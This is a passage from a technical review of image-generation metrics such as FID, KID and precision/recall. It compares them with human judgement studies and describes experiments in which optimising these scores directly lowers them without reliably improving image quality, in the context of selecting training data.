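In October 2026, Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from different directions in feature space to find out what had changed. With COCO as the reference, two thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction. They identified it mainly with simple composition, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. That label is approximate, because a direction they built separately to represent simple composition accounted for only about two fifths of the increase. Adding steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction in all six comparisons, which brought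 it closer to the reference set for the faces but further from it for COCO.

Lee and Kim call this a contradiction between FID and the quality of individual images, but it is a contradiction only if FID is supposed to measure quality. COCO contains many cluttered scenes, so a generator that makes tidy pictures of single objects matches it less well, however attractive the pictures are.

Whether a training image counts as harmful therefore depends partly on the reference set. Suppose someone deletes the cluttered scenes from a training set like COCO and retrains the generator. The generator would probably make simpler pictures and score worse against the original set. It might score better against the reduced set, which would make the deleted scenes look harmful.

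### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and his co-authors proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) partly to avoid FID's dependence on sample size. It uses the same Inception features but doesn't fit a Gaussian to them. This is an advantage because the features are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero, which rules out a true Gaussian. KID begins with a formula for the similarity of two feature vectors:

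$$k(x, y) = \Big(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\Big)^3$$

Here $x \cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching features, and $d$ is the number of features, 2,048. If $x$ and $x'$ are different real images and $y$ and $y'$ are different generated ones, the score is

$$\mathrm{KID} = \operatorname{mean} k(x, x') + \operatorname{mean} k(y, y') - 2 \operatorname{mean} k(x, y)$$

KID is near zero when real and generated images resemble each other as much as they resemble images from their own set. The formula never compares an image with itself, so the average of many estimates equals the true value at any sample size, though a single estimate can be slightly negative. In a comparison of CIFAR-10's training and test photographs, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still falling towards zero at 10,000. The number of image pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of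 images, so the researchers recommend averaging the score over several small samples.

Because its formula contains a cube, KID also compares how lopsided the distributions are, which FID does not. But it does not detect differences that appear only in higher powers. The variable that is always +1 or −1 and the standard normal variable are both symmetrical, so their KID is zero as well. They first differ in the average of the fourth power, which is 1 for the ±1 variable and 3 for the normal. In Chen's experiment, KID also failed to distinguish the optimised noise from photographs. The estimates were −0.000052 for the noise and 0.0000086 for the held-out photographs, both practically zero. Using KID alongside FID therefore offers little protection against this kind of failure.

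### Precision, recall, density and coverage

The remaining four scores count neighbours in feature space. Around each image's feature vector, the program draws a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, where $k$ is a small number such as 3. Balls are small where images are crowded and large where they are sparse. The scores then follow simple rules:

- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball.
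- Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball.
- Density is the average number of real images' balls that contain a generated image, divided by $k$.
- Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and coverage measure diversity. Density and coverage are later refinements meant to reduce the influence of outliers, which can inflate precision. For example, suppose the real "images" are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50, with $k = 3$. The third nearest neighbour of 50 is 1, so the ball around 50 stretches from 1 to 99. A generated value of 40 falls inside this ball and counts fully towards precision, even though the nearest real value is 10 away.

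Density gives the same generated value a score of only 1/3, because it lies in just one ball. But a value of 1.5 lies in all five balls and scores 5/3, so typical images can make up for bad ones. A generator that produced the two values equally often would have an average density of 1, the value expected from a perfect match, even though half its output was far from any real value.

Density can therefore also rise as variety falls. Chen tested a StyleGAN2 face generator under increasing truncation, a technique that moves its inputs towards their average so that it makes more typical faces. The reference set was the generator's own untruncated output. Between no truncation and the strongest setting, density doubled from 0.96 to 1.94 and precision rose from 0.82 to 0.96, while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Anyone choosing training images to raise precision or density would have a strong reason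 to delete the unusual ones.

Recall has the opposite weakness. If the real values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a generator produces −100, −50, 50 and 100, the generated values are so far apart that their balls contain every real value, so recall is 100% even though precision is zero. Either score alone would be misleading in Chen's tests of a diffusion model that can follow its class labels more or less strictly. The loosest setting had an average recall of 0.75 but a precision of only 0.40 to 0.65. At the strictest setting, precision was as high as 0.89 while recall fell to 0.025.

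Coverage avoids this inflation because it draws balls only around real images. But one generated image is enough to cover a ball, so coverage may not fall much if foxes make up a tenth of the real images and a hundredth of the generated ones.

Chen measured how often several scores detected two kinds of loss in the features of real photographs from 200 classes. One test removed half the classes, and the other moved every feature vector 5% closer to the average. Each comparison used two sets of 200 images, and a score that couldn't detect the change would still have indicated one by chance about 5% of the time.

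| Score | Half the classes missing | All variation reduced by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 94% | 8% |
| KID | 82% | 5% |
| Density | 5% | 92% |
| Recall | 28% | 62% |
| Coverage | 33% | 15% |

With about one image per class, each ball in these tests must have spanned several classes, so recall and coverage would probably detect missing classes more often in larger sets. Small samples are less likely to explain FID's result for reduced variation, since the score also did not worsen after the 10% reduction with 2,500 images. Someone who used FID alone to approve deletions from a training set would probably notice the loss of half the classes but could miss a slight loss of variety within every class.

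## How well the scores agree with human judgement

The papers that introduced IS and FID both describe their score as consistent with human judgement, but neither compared the score's ranking of a range of generators with a ranking based on human ratings. Later studies did, and their results depend heavily on which generators they included.

### The original evidence

Salimans and colleagues tested the Inception score on images from their best CIFAR-10 model. When they kept only the top-scoring 1% of generated images, paid annotators' accuracy at telling real images from generated ones fell from 78.7% to 71.4%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. The annotators judged only realism, so the test can't show whether the selected images were less varied.

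The researchers also scored versions of their GAN with individual techniques removed. Versions that partly collapsed got low scores. The researchers themselves judged that the scores matched image quality, but they gave no correlation coefficient.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* tested the scores on damaged photographs, without human raters. It added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or black and white specks to images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, or replaced some of the faces with ImageNet pictures. Each kind of damage was applied at three increasing strengths. FID worsened at every step for all six kinds, while the Inception score sometimes fluctuated, stayed flat or improved.

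People would surely agree that more damage is worse, so this result counts in FID's favour. But even the mildest settings were severe. The weakest noise made up a quarter of each image's pixel values, and the weakest contamination replaced a quarter of the faces. Deleting a few training photographs has a much subtler effect on a generator than changes of this size.

### A human test of 41 generators

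Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger test with 1,036 paid participants. They collected 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the face dataset FFHQ and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom, a set of bedroom photographs. Most were GANs or diffusion models. For each, they used the version and settings with the lowest FID.

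Each participant judged one generator, labelling images one at a time as real or fake with no time limit. They saw 40 practice images, then 200 test images, half real and half generated. Participants knew about the even split and saw the correct answer after every response. At least 25 people judged each generator, for a total of more than 207,000 test responses.

The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that participants labelled wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean they did no better than guessing. The best generators reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, 38.7% on bedrooms, 33.0% on ImageNet and 29.9% on faces.

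Diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than GANs did on every dataset except faces, where the two types did about equally well. Yet GANs often had better FIDs. The table shows some of the clearest disagreements.

| Dataset | Generator | Type | FID (lower is better) | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
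| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| Bedrooms | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| Bedrooms | iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |
| Faces | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.26 | 16.0% |
| Faces | StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 5.30 | 21.5% |
| Faces | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% |
| Faces | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 25.5% |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the 11 ImageNet generators but the lowest human error rate, meaning its images fooled people least often. On faces, Projected GAN and InsGen had the same FID, but InsGen fooled people more than twice as often.

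A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The next table gives the rank correlations calculated from the published scores and error rates. The last column uses the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 in place of the Inception network.

| Dataset | Generators | FID and people | DINOv2 distance and people |
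|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |

Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between people's judgements and any of the common scores that use Inception features, including IS, KID and precision. All of these correlations are imprecise because there were so few generators per dataset. For example, a rough 95% interval for the correlation between FID and human judgement on ImageNet is −0.7 to 0.5, which rules out close agreement but not a moderate positive relationship.

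The researchers concluded that scoring images with the Inception network is unfair to diffusion models, and they recommended DINOv2 instead. The ImageNet and bedroom results strongly support this, but the face results do not, because the DINOv2 distance matched human judgement no better than FID did.

### Realism, variety and families of generator

The human error rate measures only realism, while FID also depends on variety, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. To illustrate this, Stein and his co-authors ran DiT, a diffusion model, at its usual setting and again with much stronger guidance, which pushes each image towards a typical example of its class. Stronger guidance raised the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, but FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24.

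The worse FID for the strongly guided version of DiT correctly reflected a loss of variety within each class. The researchers measured this variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. Using DINOv2 features and 100 images per class, they got 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for ordinary DiT and 5.6 for the strongly guided version. Leaving that version out raises FID's rank correlation with human judgement on ImageNet from −0.15 to 0.14, which is still weak.

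Variety doesn't explain the remaining disagreements well. GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models on ImageNet, even though their variety within classes was closer to that of real photographs. The researchers also checked whether participants mistook unusual photographs for fakes, which would have penalised varied generators. On ImageNet and faces, participants were no more likely to judge a real image fake if it was rare. On the other two datasets, rarity and being judged fake were weakly related, mainly because the "real" images included computer-rendered scenes and poor-quality pictures.

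The type of generator explains more of the disagreement between FID and people. Excluding the strongly guided model, FID and people had a rank correlation of 0.8 on the five remaining ImageNet diffusion models. They also ranked the three standard diffusion models for bedrooms in the same order. Much of the disagreement on these datasets therefore arises when FID compares diffusion models with other types. This is encouraging for data selection, which normally involves comparing two versions of the same architecture.

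The evidence for GANs is weaker. The rank correlation among the six face GANs was only 0.21, and of the three bedroom GANs, the one with the worst FID fooled people most often. But these GANs had different architectures, and six generators are too few for a precise estimate. A GAN's design can also affect its FID independently of quality. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAN whose ImageNet-pretrained network gave it an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, although people rated it worse.

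They also suggest why FID does poorly on faces. ImageNet has no class for people, so the Inception network responds to whatever else it recognises. The researchers added one generated image at a time to a set of 49,999 and calculated which parts of the new image most affected FID. In pictures of faces, these parts were usually outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties, whereas in pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, they were more often on the animal. A training photograph could therefore look harmful because of its background or the person's clothes, even if it helped the generator make better faces.

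The way Stein's team chose the generators may also have weakened the correlations. They picked versions with the lowest FID, and many of the generators had some of the best FIDs. A measure's correlation with the true goal tends to be lower among cases already selected by that measure, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example. The same would apply to a procedure that searched many possible deletions and kept those with the best predicted FIDs.

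### Evidence from 2026

Jia and colleagues argued in March 2026 that recognition features miss texture and sharpness. They also compared several scores with human preferences for newer generators, most of which make images from text. On the HPDv3 benchmark, across nine generators and a set of real images, they reported a rank correlation with human preferences of 0.65 for FID, 0.49 for the Inception score, and 0.78 for a Fréchet distance on features from a DINO network.

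The figure for FID depends on the weakest generators. Among the six with the highest human scores, the rank correlation is about −0.6. Of these, Kolors had the highest human score but the worst FID, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the lowest human score but the best FID. These "human" scores may not come directly from people's answers, because HPDv3 consists of comparisons between images and some model must have converted them into a score for each generator.

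The paper's other comparison uses AGIQA, a set of generated images with human ratings. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between FID and the ratings of six generators, but the FIDs and ratings it prints give a correlation of only 0.26. SDXL had the highest rating but the second-worst FID. Neither comparison isolates the loss of texture, since the generators also differ in style, composition and subject.

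Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *WaiT for the Signal*. They pointed out that FID discards fine detail when it shrinks large images to 299 pixels, and they evaluated two alternatives. The first, 5-crop FID, runs the Inception network on five full-resolution patches of each image, taken from the four corners and the centre. The second computes a Fréchet distance on wavelet coefficients instead of Inception features, because the coefficients record fine texture directly.

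In July the researchers compared both scores with human judgements in PIPAL, a collection of clean photographs and damaged copies. The damage includes blur, noise and the artefacts that GANs leave when they enlarge pictures. PIPAL has about 1.13 million human judgements, expressed as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against each other. For each of 116 groups of distortions, they averaged the ratings and measured the distance between the damaged images and the clean ones.

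The correlation with people's ratings was 0.695 for 5-crop FID and 0.708 for the wavelet score, so each score accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation). If the Inception network's training had removed most of the detail that people care about, the wavelet score should have done much better. The small difference suggests that, for this kind of damage, Inception features at full resolution keep much of the relevant information.

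The researchers didn't report a result for ordinary FID, so the test can't show how much shrinking the images reduces agreement with human judgement. The test is also easier in one respect than comparing generators, because the damaged copies show the same kinds of scene as the originals and variety hardly matters.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues ran a preference study on generators trained to reduce Fréchet distances directly, so its results are better evidence about optimising such scores than about their ordinary use.

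### Failed training, strong generators and small changes

A single correlation between a score and human judgement combines the score's ability to tell very bad generators from good ones, to rank good ones, and to detect a small change in one model. The evidence is much better for some of these abilities than for others.

FID is good for identifying very bad generators. In Stein's CIFAR-10 data, each of the eight generators with FIDs below 5 fooled people more often than any of the other five, which had FIDs above 17. Human error rates were between 33.6% and 43.7% for the first group and between 8.8% and 20.6% for the second.

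Agreement with human judgement is the main reason practitioners trust FID for spotting failed training and following a single run. For *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, FID was computed every 1,000 updates for one type of GAN, and each training run was repeated eight times. In some runs FID fell and then began to rise, so the researchers knew when to stop. A GAN's own losses often fail to give such warnings. The researchers also used FID to find learning rates that kept training stable. On celebrity faces and bedrooms, all the runs with the conventional update rule eventually diverged, and their best FIDs before that were 21.4 and 70.4. The paper's new rule reached 12.5 and 57.5.

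Many of FID's faults matter less within one run. The architecture, reference set and image processing stay the same, so any bias they cause is likely to stay similar. FID can also reveal a loss of variety that raters may miss when they see one picture at a time. After their study, Stein and his co-authors still recommended a Fréchet distance and wanted to replace only the network that supplies the features.

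The scores agree less well with human judgement among good generators, even where the overall correlation is high. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with human judgement falls from 0.95 across all the generators to 0.6 among the six with the best FID. On faces, it falls from 0.42 to 0.17 after removing the generator that fooled people least often, which had an FID of 34.88. Including a few obviously bad generators in a comparison can therefore make a score look much more reliable than it is for choosing between good ones.

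Choosing training data depends mostly on detecting small changes in the generator, because removing a few images from a large training set usually alters it only slightly. None of these human studies retrained a generator on slightly different data and asked people to judge the results. The closest evidence comes from much larger changes to a single model.

In Stein's ImageNet data, adding guidance to ADM lowered its FID from 11.84 to 5.58, while the human error rate went from 26.6% to 24.8%. The difference in error rates was smaller than its standard error, so there is no sign that the images became more realistic. Guidance may have changed their variety or the mix of images within each class in ways that this test couldn't detect. A more extreme case is JPEG compression, which greatly worsened FID in tests by Parmar and colleagues with hardly any visible change to the images.

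Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered the FIDs of several GANs by about 10% by choosing which generated images to count. They suggested that a change of this size might be too small for people to judge reliably, though they didn't measure the smallest change people can judge. Dufour and colleagues found that chance variation in FID between training runs can be much smaller than 10%. With enough repeated runs, researchers could therefore establish that deleting some training images had improved FID by, say, 3%, and still not know whether people would notice a difference in the generated images.

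Testing this with people would be expensive. With 25 participants per generator, the error rates in Stein's study typically had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, it would take about 450 participants for each version of the generator to make a one-point difference twice its standard error, and about 1,800 for a half-point difference. Having the same people judge both versions could reduce these numbers. Showing them only the kinds of picture that the deleted images were likely to affect, such as foxes seen from unusual angles, could also help, but this narrower test would miss any changes elsewhere.

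## What happens when a score is optimised

Most of the generators in the human studies were trained in the ordinary way. Researchers have also optimised the scores directly, by choosing among finished images, editing pixels and training generators to lower FID. The scores improved each time, but whether the images also improved depended largely on what the optimiser could change.

### Choosing among finished images

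The mildest method leaves the generator unchanged and selects which of its images to count. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried this after finding that FID on face photographs responds more to things like seat belts than to faces. They traced this to FID's features, which are only one linear step away from ImageNet's classes. In pictures of faces, the regions that most affected FID coincided with the object the network ranked first. As a check, they added noise to half of the pixels at a time, and FID rose more when they chose the half that seemed to matter most.

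If the features mostly record ImageNet classes, FID should improve when each class is as common among generated images as among real ones. In the first test, the researchers classified 50,000 real faces and counted how many fell into each class. They then went through faces generated by StyleGAN2, keeping each one only if its class had not yet reached the count for real faces. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%. The Fréchet distance in CLIP features, which don't depend on ImageNet's classes, fell by only 0.7%.

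The second test searched for the best possible selection. The researchers generated 250,000 faces and gave each one a weight $w_i$. A program computed the mean of their features $f_i$ as a weighted average,

$$\mu_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the covariance in a similar way. It then adjusted the weights over roughly 100,000 rounds to make FID as low as possible. Finally, it drew 50,000 faces at random, using the weights as probabilities, so that the same face could appear more than once. The table shows how the selection changed Fréchet distances in four feature spaces.

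| Network | What it learned from | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | ImageNet classes | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Images without class labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

KID fell by 87.5%, although the program was not optimising it. A variant of KID that is sensitive to every difference between two feature distributions fell by 88.1%. Chen's optimised noise had worked because FID compares only means and covariances, but here the weakness is in the features themselves, so a better formula would not remove it.

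The researchers saw no clear improvement in the selected faces. They compared the tenth of the images with the smallest weights to the tenth with the largest, and found similar proportions of realistic faces and obvious flaws, so the search had not simply thrown out the bad images. They allowed that the results might have improved in some minor way. The selected set was arguably better in one respect, since objects like bow ties appeared at a rate closer to that in the real photographs. But people who want realistic faces rarely care much about that, and a drop of two thirds in FID would normally suggest a far better generator. On four other datasets, of cats, cars, places and dogs, FID fell by between 42% and 72% and the CLIP distance by between 5% and 11%.

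FID can also be too favourable when nobody is trying to lower it. For example, people rated Projected FastGAN worse than StyleGAN2 despite its similar FID. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. When Kynkäänniemi and his co-authors compared versions of the two GANs with similar FID and recall, Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions and its CLIP distance was much worse. The classifier probably steered the generator towards reproducing ImageNet-like details of the training photographs, which lowered FID more than it improved the faces.

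Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect similar interference when an ImageNet classifier helps choose the training images, and they cite the filter by DeVries and colleagues as an example. They didn't test this, because their experiments selected generated images. Removing training photographs can change how often the generator makes some kinds of picture, although it can't discard a particular generated face. If a generator makes too many people in bow ties, deleting training photographs of bow ties would probably make it generate fewer of them and lower FID without making any face more realistic.

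They were less worried about small changes to training. Drawing on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, they wrote that FID gains from adjusting training settings generally seem to bring better images. Problems arise when two setups differ enough for one to reproduce incidental details more closely. A procedure that chooses which photographs to delete by their effect on FID may favour those details, even though retraining on a slightly smaller dataset looks like a small change.

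### Editing pixels

An optimiser that edits pixels has far more freedom, because it can change each image separately in ways that an ordinary generator would not. Barratt and Sharma used this method to reach their Inception score of 900. They took images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and assigned them target classes in turn, from the first ImageNet class to the last. For each image, they calculated how a change in each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence in the target class, then moved every pixel slightly to increase that confidence. After 100 repetitions, the classifier was nearly certain about every image, and the classes came up about equally often. Starting from random pixels gave a score of 986, while the best published models at the time scored around 10.

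Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, used a similar method to make images of noise that scored well. At the size of ImageNet images, the noise scored 136.8 and real ImageNet images scored 250.7. At the size of CIFAR-10 images, the noise scored 94.9 and real photographs scored 11.5.

Alfarra and colleagues also made noise with a good FID. For each real photograph, they started with random pixels and adjusted them until the Inception features were close to the photograph's. The resulting images looked like static but had an FID of 1.05 from ImageNet. This figure isn't comparable with a generator's FID, because the reference set contained the photographs used to make the noise. Still, the result points to a deeper problem than Chen's noise, which matched only the mean and covariance of a set of photographs. Because Alfarra and colleagues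 matched the features image by image, their noise would probably also do well on KID, precision and other scores that use Inception features.

The same team made good images score badly. They changed ImageNet photographs by amounts too small to see, which raised FID from 0 to about 7,900 and cut the Inception score from 250.7 to 2.9. In an experiment in *MIND* (2026), invisible pixel changes instead improved FID, reducing it to 11.2% of its original value. The paper proposes another distance that such changes affect much less.

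A more restricted test by Alfarra and colleagues is closer to data selection. They changed only the random input to a StyleGAN2 face generator, so every result was an image the generator could make. When they tried to make FID worse, it rose from 2.65 to 31.68, whereas editing pixels had raised it into the thousands. The faces also developed obvious flaws, so the worse score at least partly reflected worse images. With truncated inputs, which give more typical faces, FID rose from about 21 to 34, but the faces still looked good.

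These experiments used different datasets, and optimising for good scores might work differently from optimising for bad ones. But the results suggest that having to go through a generator limits how far a score can move without a visible change in the images.

Alfarra's team also replaced the Inception network with a version trained to resist small pixel changes. When they repeated the attack against this version, new changes of the same maximum size raised the distance only to 4.5, compared with about 7,900 for ordinary FID. That is a small effect on the new measure, where ordinary StyleGAN2 faces had a distance of 113.8 from real ones. This defence does not obviously protect against a shift in how often a generator makes pictures of bow ties.

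### Training a generator to lower FID

Training a generator to lower FID gives the optimiser more freedom than selecting images but less than editing pixels. It can change how every image looks, but only through the one network that makes them all. For years this was impractical because a reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, far more than a normal training batch, and working out how each of the generator's weights affects that many images at once takes too much computation. When Yang and colleagues trained a one-step generator called pMF-B using FID estimated from batches of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

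In April 2026 they introduced a method called FD-loss that avoids this problem. It starts with a trained generator and with the mean and covariance of the real images' features, which a program computes once. At each step, the generator makes a batch of 1,024 images. The program combines the mean of their features, $\mu_{\text{batch}}$, with a running average from earlier steps:

$$\mu_t = 0.999\,\mu_{t-1} + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

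The program keeps a similar running average for the covariance. It then computes the Fréchet distance from these averages and adjusts the generator's weights to reduce it. The program treats everything from earlier steps as fixed, so only the current batch needs the heavy computation. The estimate therefore reflects many thousands of images but takes about as much computation as one thousand. Another version of the method stores the features of recent images in a queue instead of averaging them.

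Since FID was now the training target, the researchers needed another measure of progress. They called it FDr6, an average over six feature spaces. For each network $i$, they divided the generated images' Fréchet distance from the ImageNet training set by the distance of real validation images from the same set:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

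FDr6 averages a ratio across six networks that were trained in several ways: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. Validation images score 1 by definition, and lower scores are better. The measure still compares only means and covariances, and networks with large ratios dominate the average. For the original pMF-B, the ratio was 31.0 with SigLIP but only 2.0 with Inception. Yang and his co-authors present FDr6 as a more robust automatic measure than FID, but not as a replacement for human judgement.

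The table gives FID followed by FDr6 for four of their generators. They trained one version of each on Inception features alone and another on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together.

| Generator | Original | Trained on Inception | Trained on three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 / 13.70 | 0.77 / 10.66 | 0.85 / 3.50 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 / 15.29 | 0.79 / 11.34 | 0.88 / 5.56 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 / 15.65 | 0.76 / 22.48 | 1.00 / 5.53 |
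| pMF-H | 2.29 / 6.87 | 0.72 / 4.86 | 0.77 / 1.89 |

A version of pMF-H had the lowest FID, 0.72, while real validation images had an FID of 1.68. Its images were therefore closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were, as measured by the mean and covariance of their Inception features. But the same version had an FDr6 of 4.86, which means its images were on average nearly five times as far from the training set as real photographs were across the six feature spaces.

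FID and FDr6 conflict most sharply for JiT-B. Training on Inception features improved its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened its FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48. The comparison is not quite fair, because the original JiT-B took 50 steps to make an image and FD-loss turned it into a one-step generator, which is a harder task. The generators in the table that already worked in one step improved on both measures. However, when the queue held 500,000 images, many from outdated versions of the generator, the FID of pMF-B, a one-step generator, improved from 3.31 to 1.22 while its FDr6 worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

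Even when both measures improved, they improved by different amounts. In a shorter run of pMF-B on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 76%, the DINOv2 ratio by 26% and the CLIP ratio by 10%. This resembles the pattern for the reweighted faces, but Yang and colleagues judged the new images visibly better than the originals, so part of the improvement in FID was real. The result fits the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which quality rises, but by less than the measure suggests.

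Training pMF-B on newer networks improved object structure but worsened its FID. With SigLIP alone, FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71 while FDr6 fell from 13.70 to 5.85. A researcher who used FID to choose between the two versions would have kept the original.

Harder optimisation made the images worse. In a stress test, the team optimised pMF-B for Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one, so that each update changed the generator much more. The Inception score reached 660, compared with 232 for real validation images, but the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. FDr6 rose to 50.66. The FID was 2.09, better than the original generator's 3.31, so checking the Inception score against FID would not have exposed the problem. Early experiments also repeatedly produced generators that made poor images despite Inception scores between 500 and 900 and FIDs between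 0.9 and 2.1.

### Training on several feature spaces together

The versions trained on three networks did much better on FDr6 and only slightly worse on FID. The three networks' distances differed in size, so the training program divided each by its current value to make them count about equally. Some improvement in FDr6 was expected, because those networks make up half of the measure. CLIP is a fairer test because it was not used in training. In the shorter runs of pMF-B, training on three networks lowered the CLIP ratio from 23.3 to 9.8, while training on Inception alone lowered it only to 21.1.

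Participants preferred images from the trained generators to those from the originals in all three families tested, pMF, iMF and JiT. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 valid votes from 17 people. For each vote, a participant compared two anonymous grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Both generators started from the same random inputs.

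All the trained generators in this study used three networks, so the votes don't show whether people would also prefer a generator trained on FID alone. The votes also don't measure variety across a whole class. Participants preferred real photographs even to pMF-H, whose FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. FDr6 ranked the two correctly, with 1.89 for pMF-H and 1 for the photographs.

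In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether FD-loss made generated images more useful as training data. They trained diffusion models to make synthetic scans of liver and brain tumours, added these scans to the training data of a program that outlines tumours, and tested the program on real scans from other patients. The table shows how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones for the two liver datasets, where 100% is a perfect match. The medical network is MedDINOv3, which was trained on abdominal CT scans.

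| Synthetic scans | First liver dataset | Second liver dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Without FD-loss | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| FD-loss on Inception features | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| FD-loss on medical features | 52.3% | 64.5% |

The same optimisation method helped with medical features but seemed to do harm with Inception features. Marshall and colleagues compared four networks on each dataset and reported the best as their main result, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The gains were smaller for brain tumours, where rotating, flipping and distorting real scans gave slightly better overlap than adding synthetic ones. Even so, the test is valuable because its outcome didn't depend on Fréchet distances or visual impressions.

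### Changing the feature space during training

Adding more networks leaves fewer weaknesses to exploit, but a generator can still exploit whatever they all miss. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem Fréchet hacking. They demonstrated it in August by adding the same clearly visible pattern of noise to every image from pMF-B, which lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. An optimiser can therefore improve the score while making the pictures worse, without editing each image separately.

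Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training on Inception features, JiT-B's Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. This is better evidence of exploitation than the model's before-and-after comparison, because the generator was already generating images in one step at both points.

Their remedy adds another network whose features change during training. The generator and this network are updated in turn, much as in a GAN. The generator first reduces the Fréchet distances in the three fixed feature spaces and the changing one. The extra network then adjusts its features to maximise the remaining difference between real and generated images. If the generated images have a flaw that the fixed networks miss, the extra network may learn to detect it.

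Without a further restriction, the extra network could also inflate the Fréchet distance by scaling up its features. Multiplying them all by 10 would multiply the distance by 100 without revealing anything new about the images. The method prevents this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have roughly the same mean and covariance. When the researchers left this step out, FID rose to 10.69 and the images became much worse.

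With the rescaling, results improved even in feature spaces not used in training. For JiT-B, the average ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP fell from 8.45 with ordinary FD-loss to 6.03. FID fell from 1.00 to 0.79 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 3.92. The gains were much smaller for pMF generators. For pMF-H, the average over those three networks fell only from 2.69 to 2.50. Example images from Gao and colleagues also show cleaner textures and fewer artifacts, but these are weaker evidence than a preference study.

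The extra computing time doesn't explain the improvement. When ordinary FD-loss training continued on JiT-B for as long as the paper's own method took, FDr6 worsened from 5.53 to 7.70 and FID from 1.00 to 1.71. The longer training therefore made both scores worse, rather than improving FID at the expense of quality.

The method would be awkward to use for choosing training data, because comparing two training sets requires the same measure for both, and this measure changes with the generator. Researchers could freeze the extra network after training and use it as a score, but a procedure that then searched for training examples to delete would again be optimising a fixed score.

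### How much freedom removing training images allows

The cases above differ in what the optimiser could change and in whether the images could really get better.

| What the optimiser could change | FID before | FID after | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 250,000 generated faces to count | 5.30 | 1.78 | No clear improvement |
| One noise pattern added to every image | 3.31 | 2.56 | Visibly worse |
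| All the weights of pMF-B, trained on Inception features | 3.31 | 0.77 | Better, by the researchers' own judgement |
| Every pixel of every image, starting from noise | – | 1.05 | Unrecognisable |

Adjusting more weights does not always lead to more exploitation of the metric. The pMF-B generator has 118 million weights, far more than the 250,000 that the program adjusted to select faces, yet training it improved the images. Selection could not repair a distorted face, so it could lower FID only by changing how often each kind of face appeared. Training could lower FID both by correcting visible faults and by exploiting the features FID uses, and at moderate strength it apparently did some of both.

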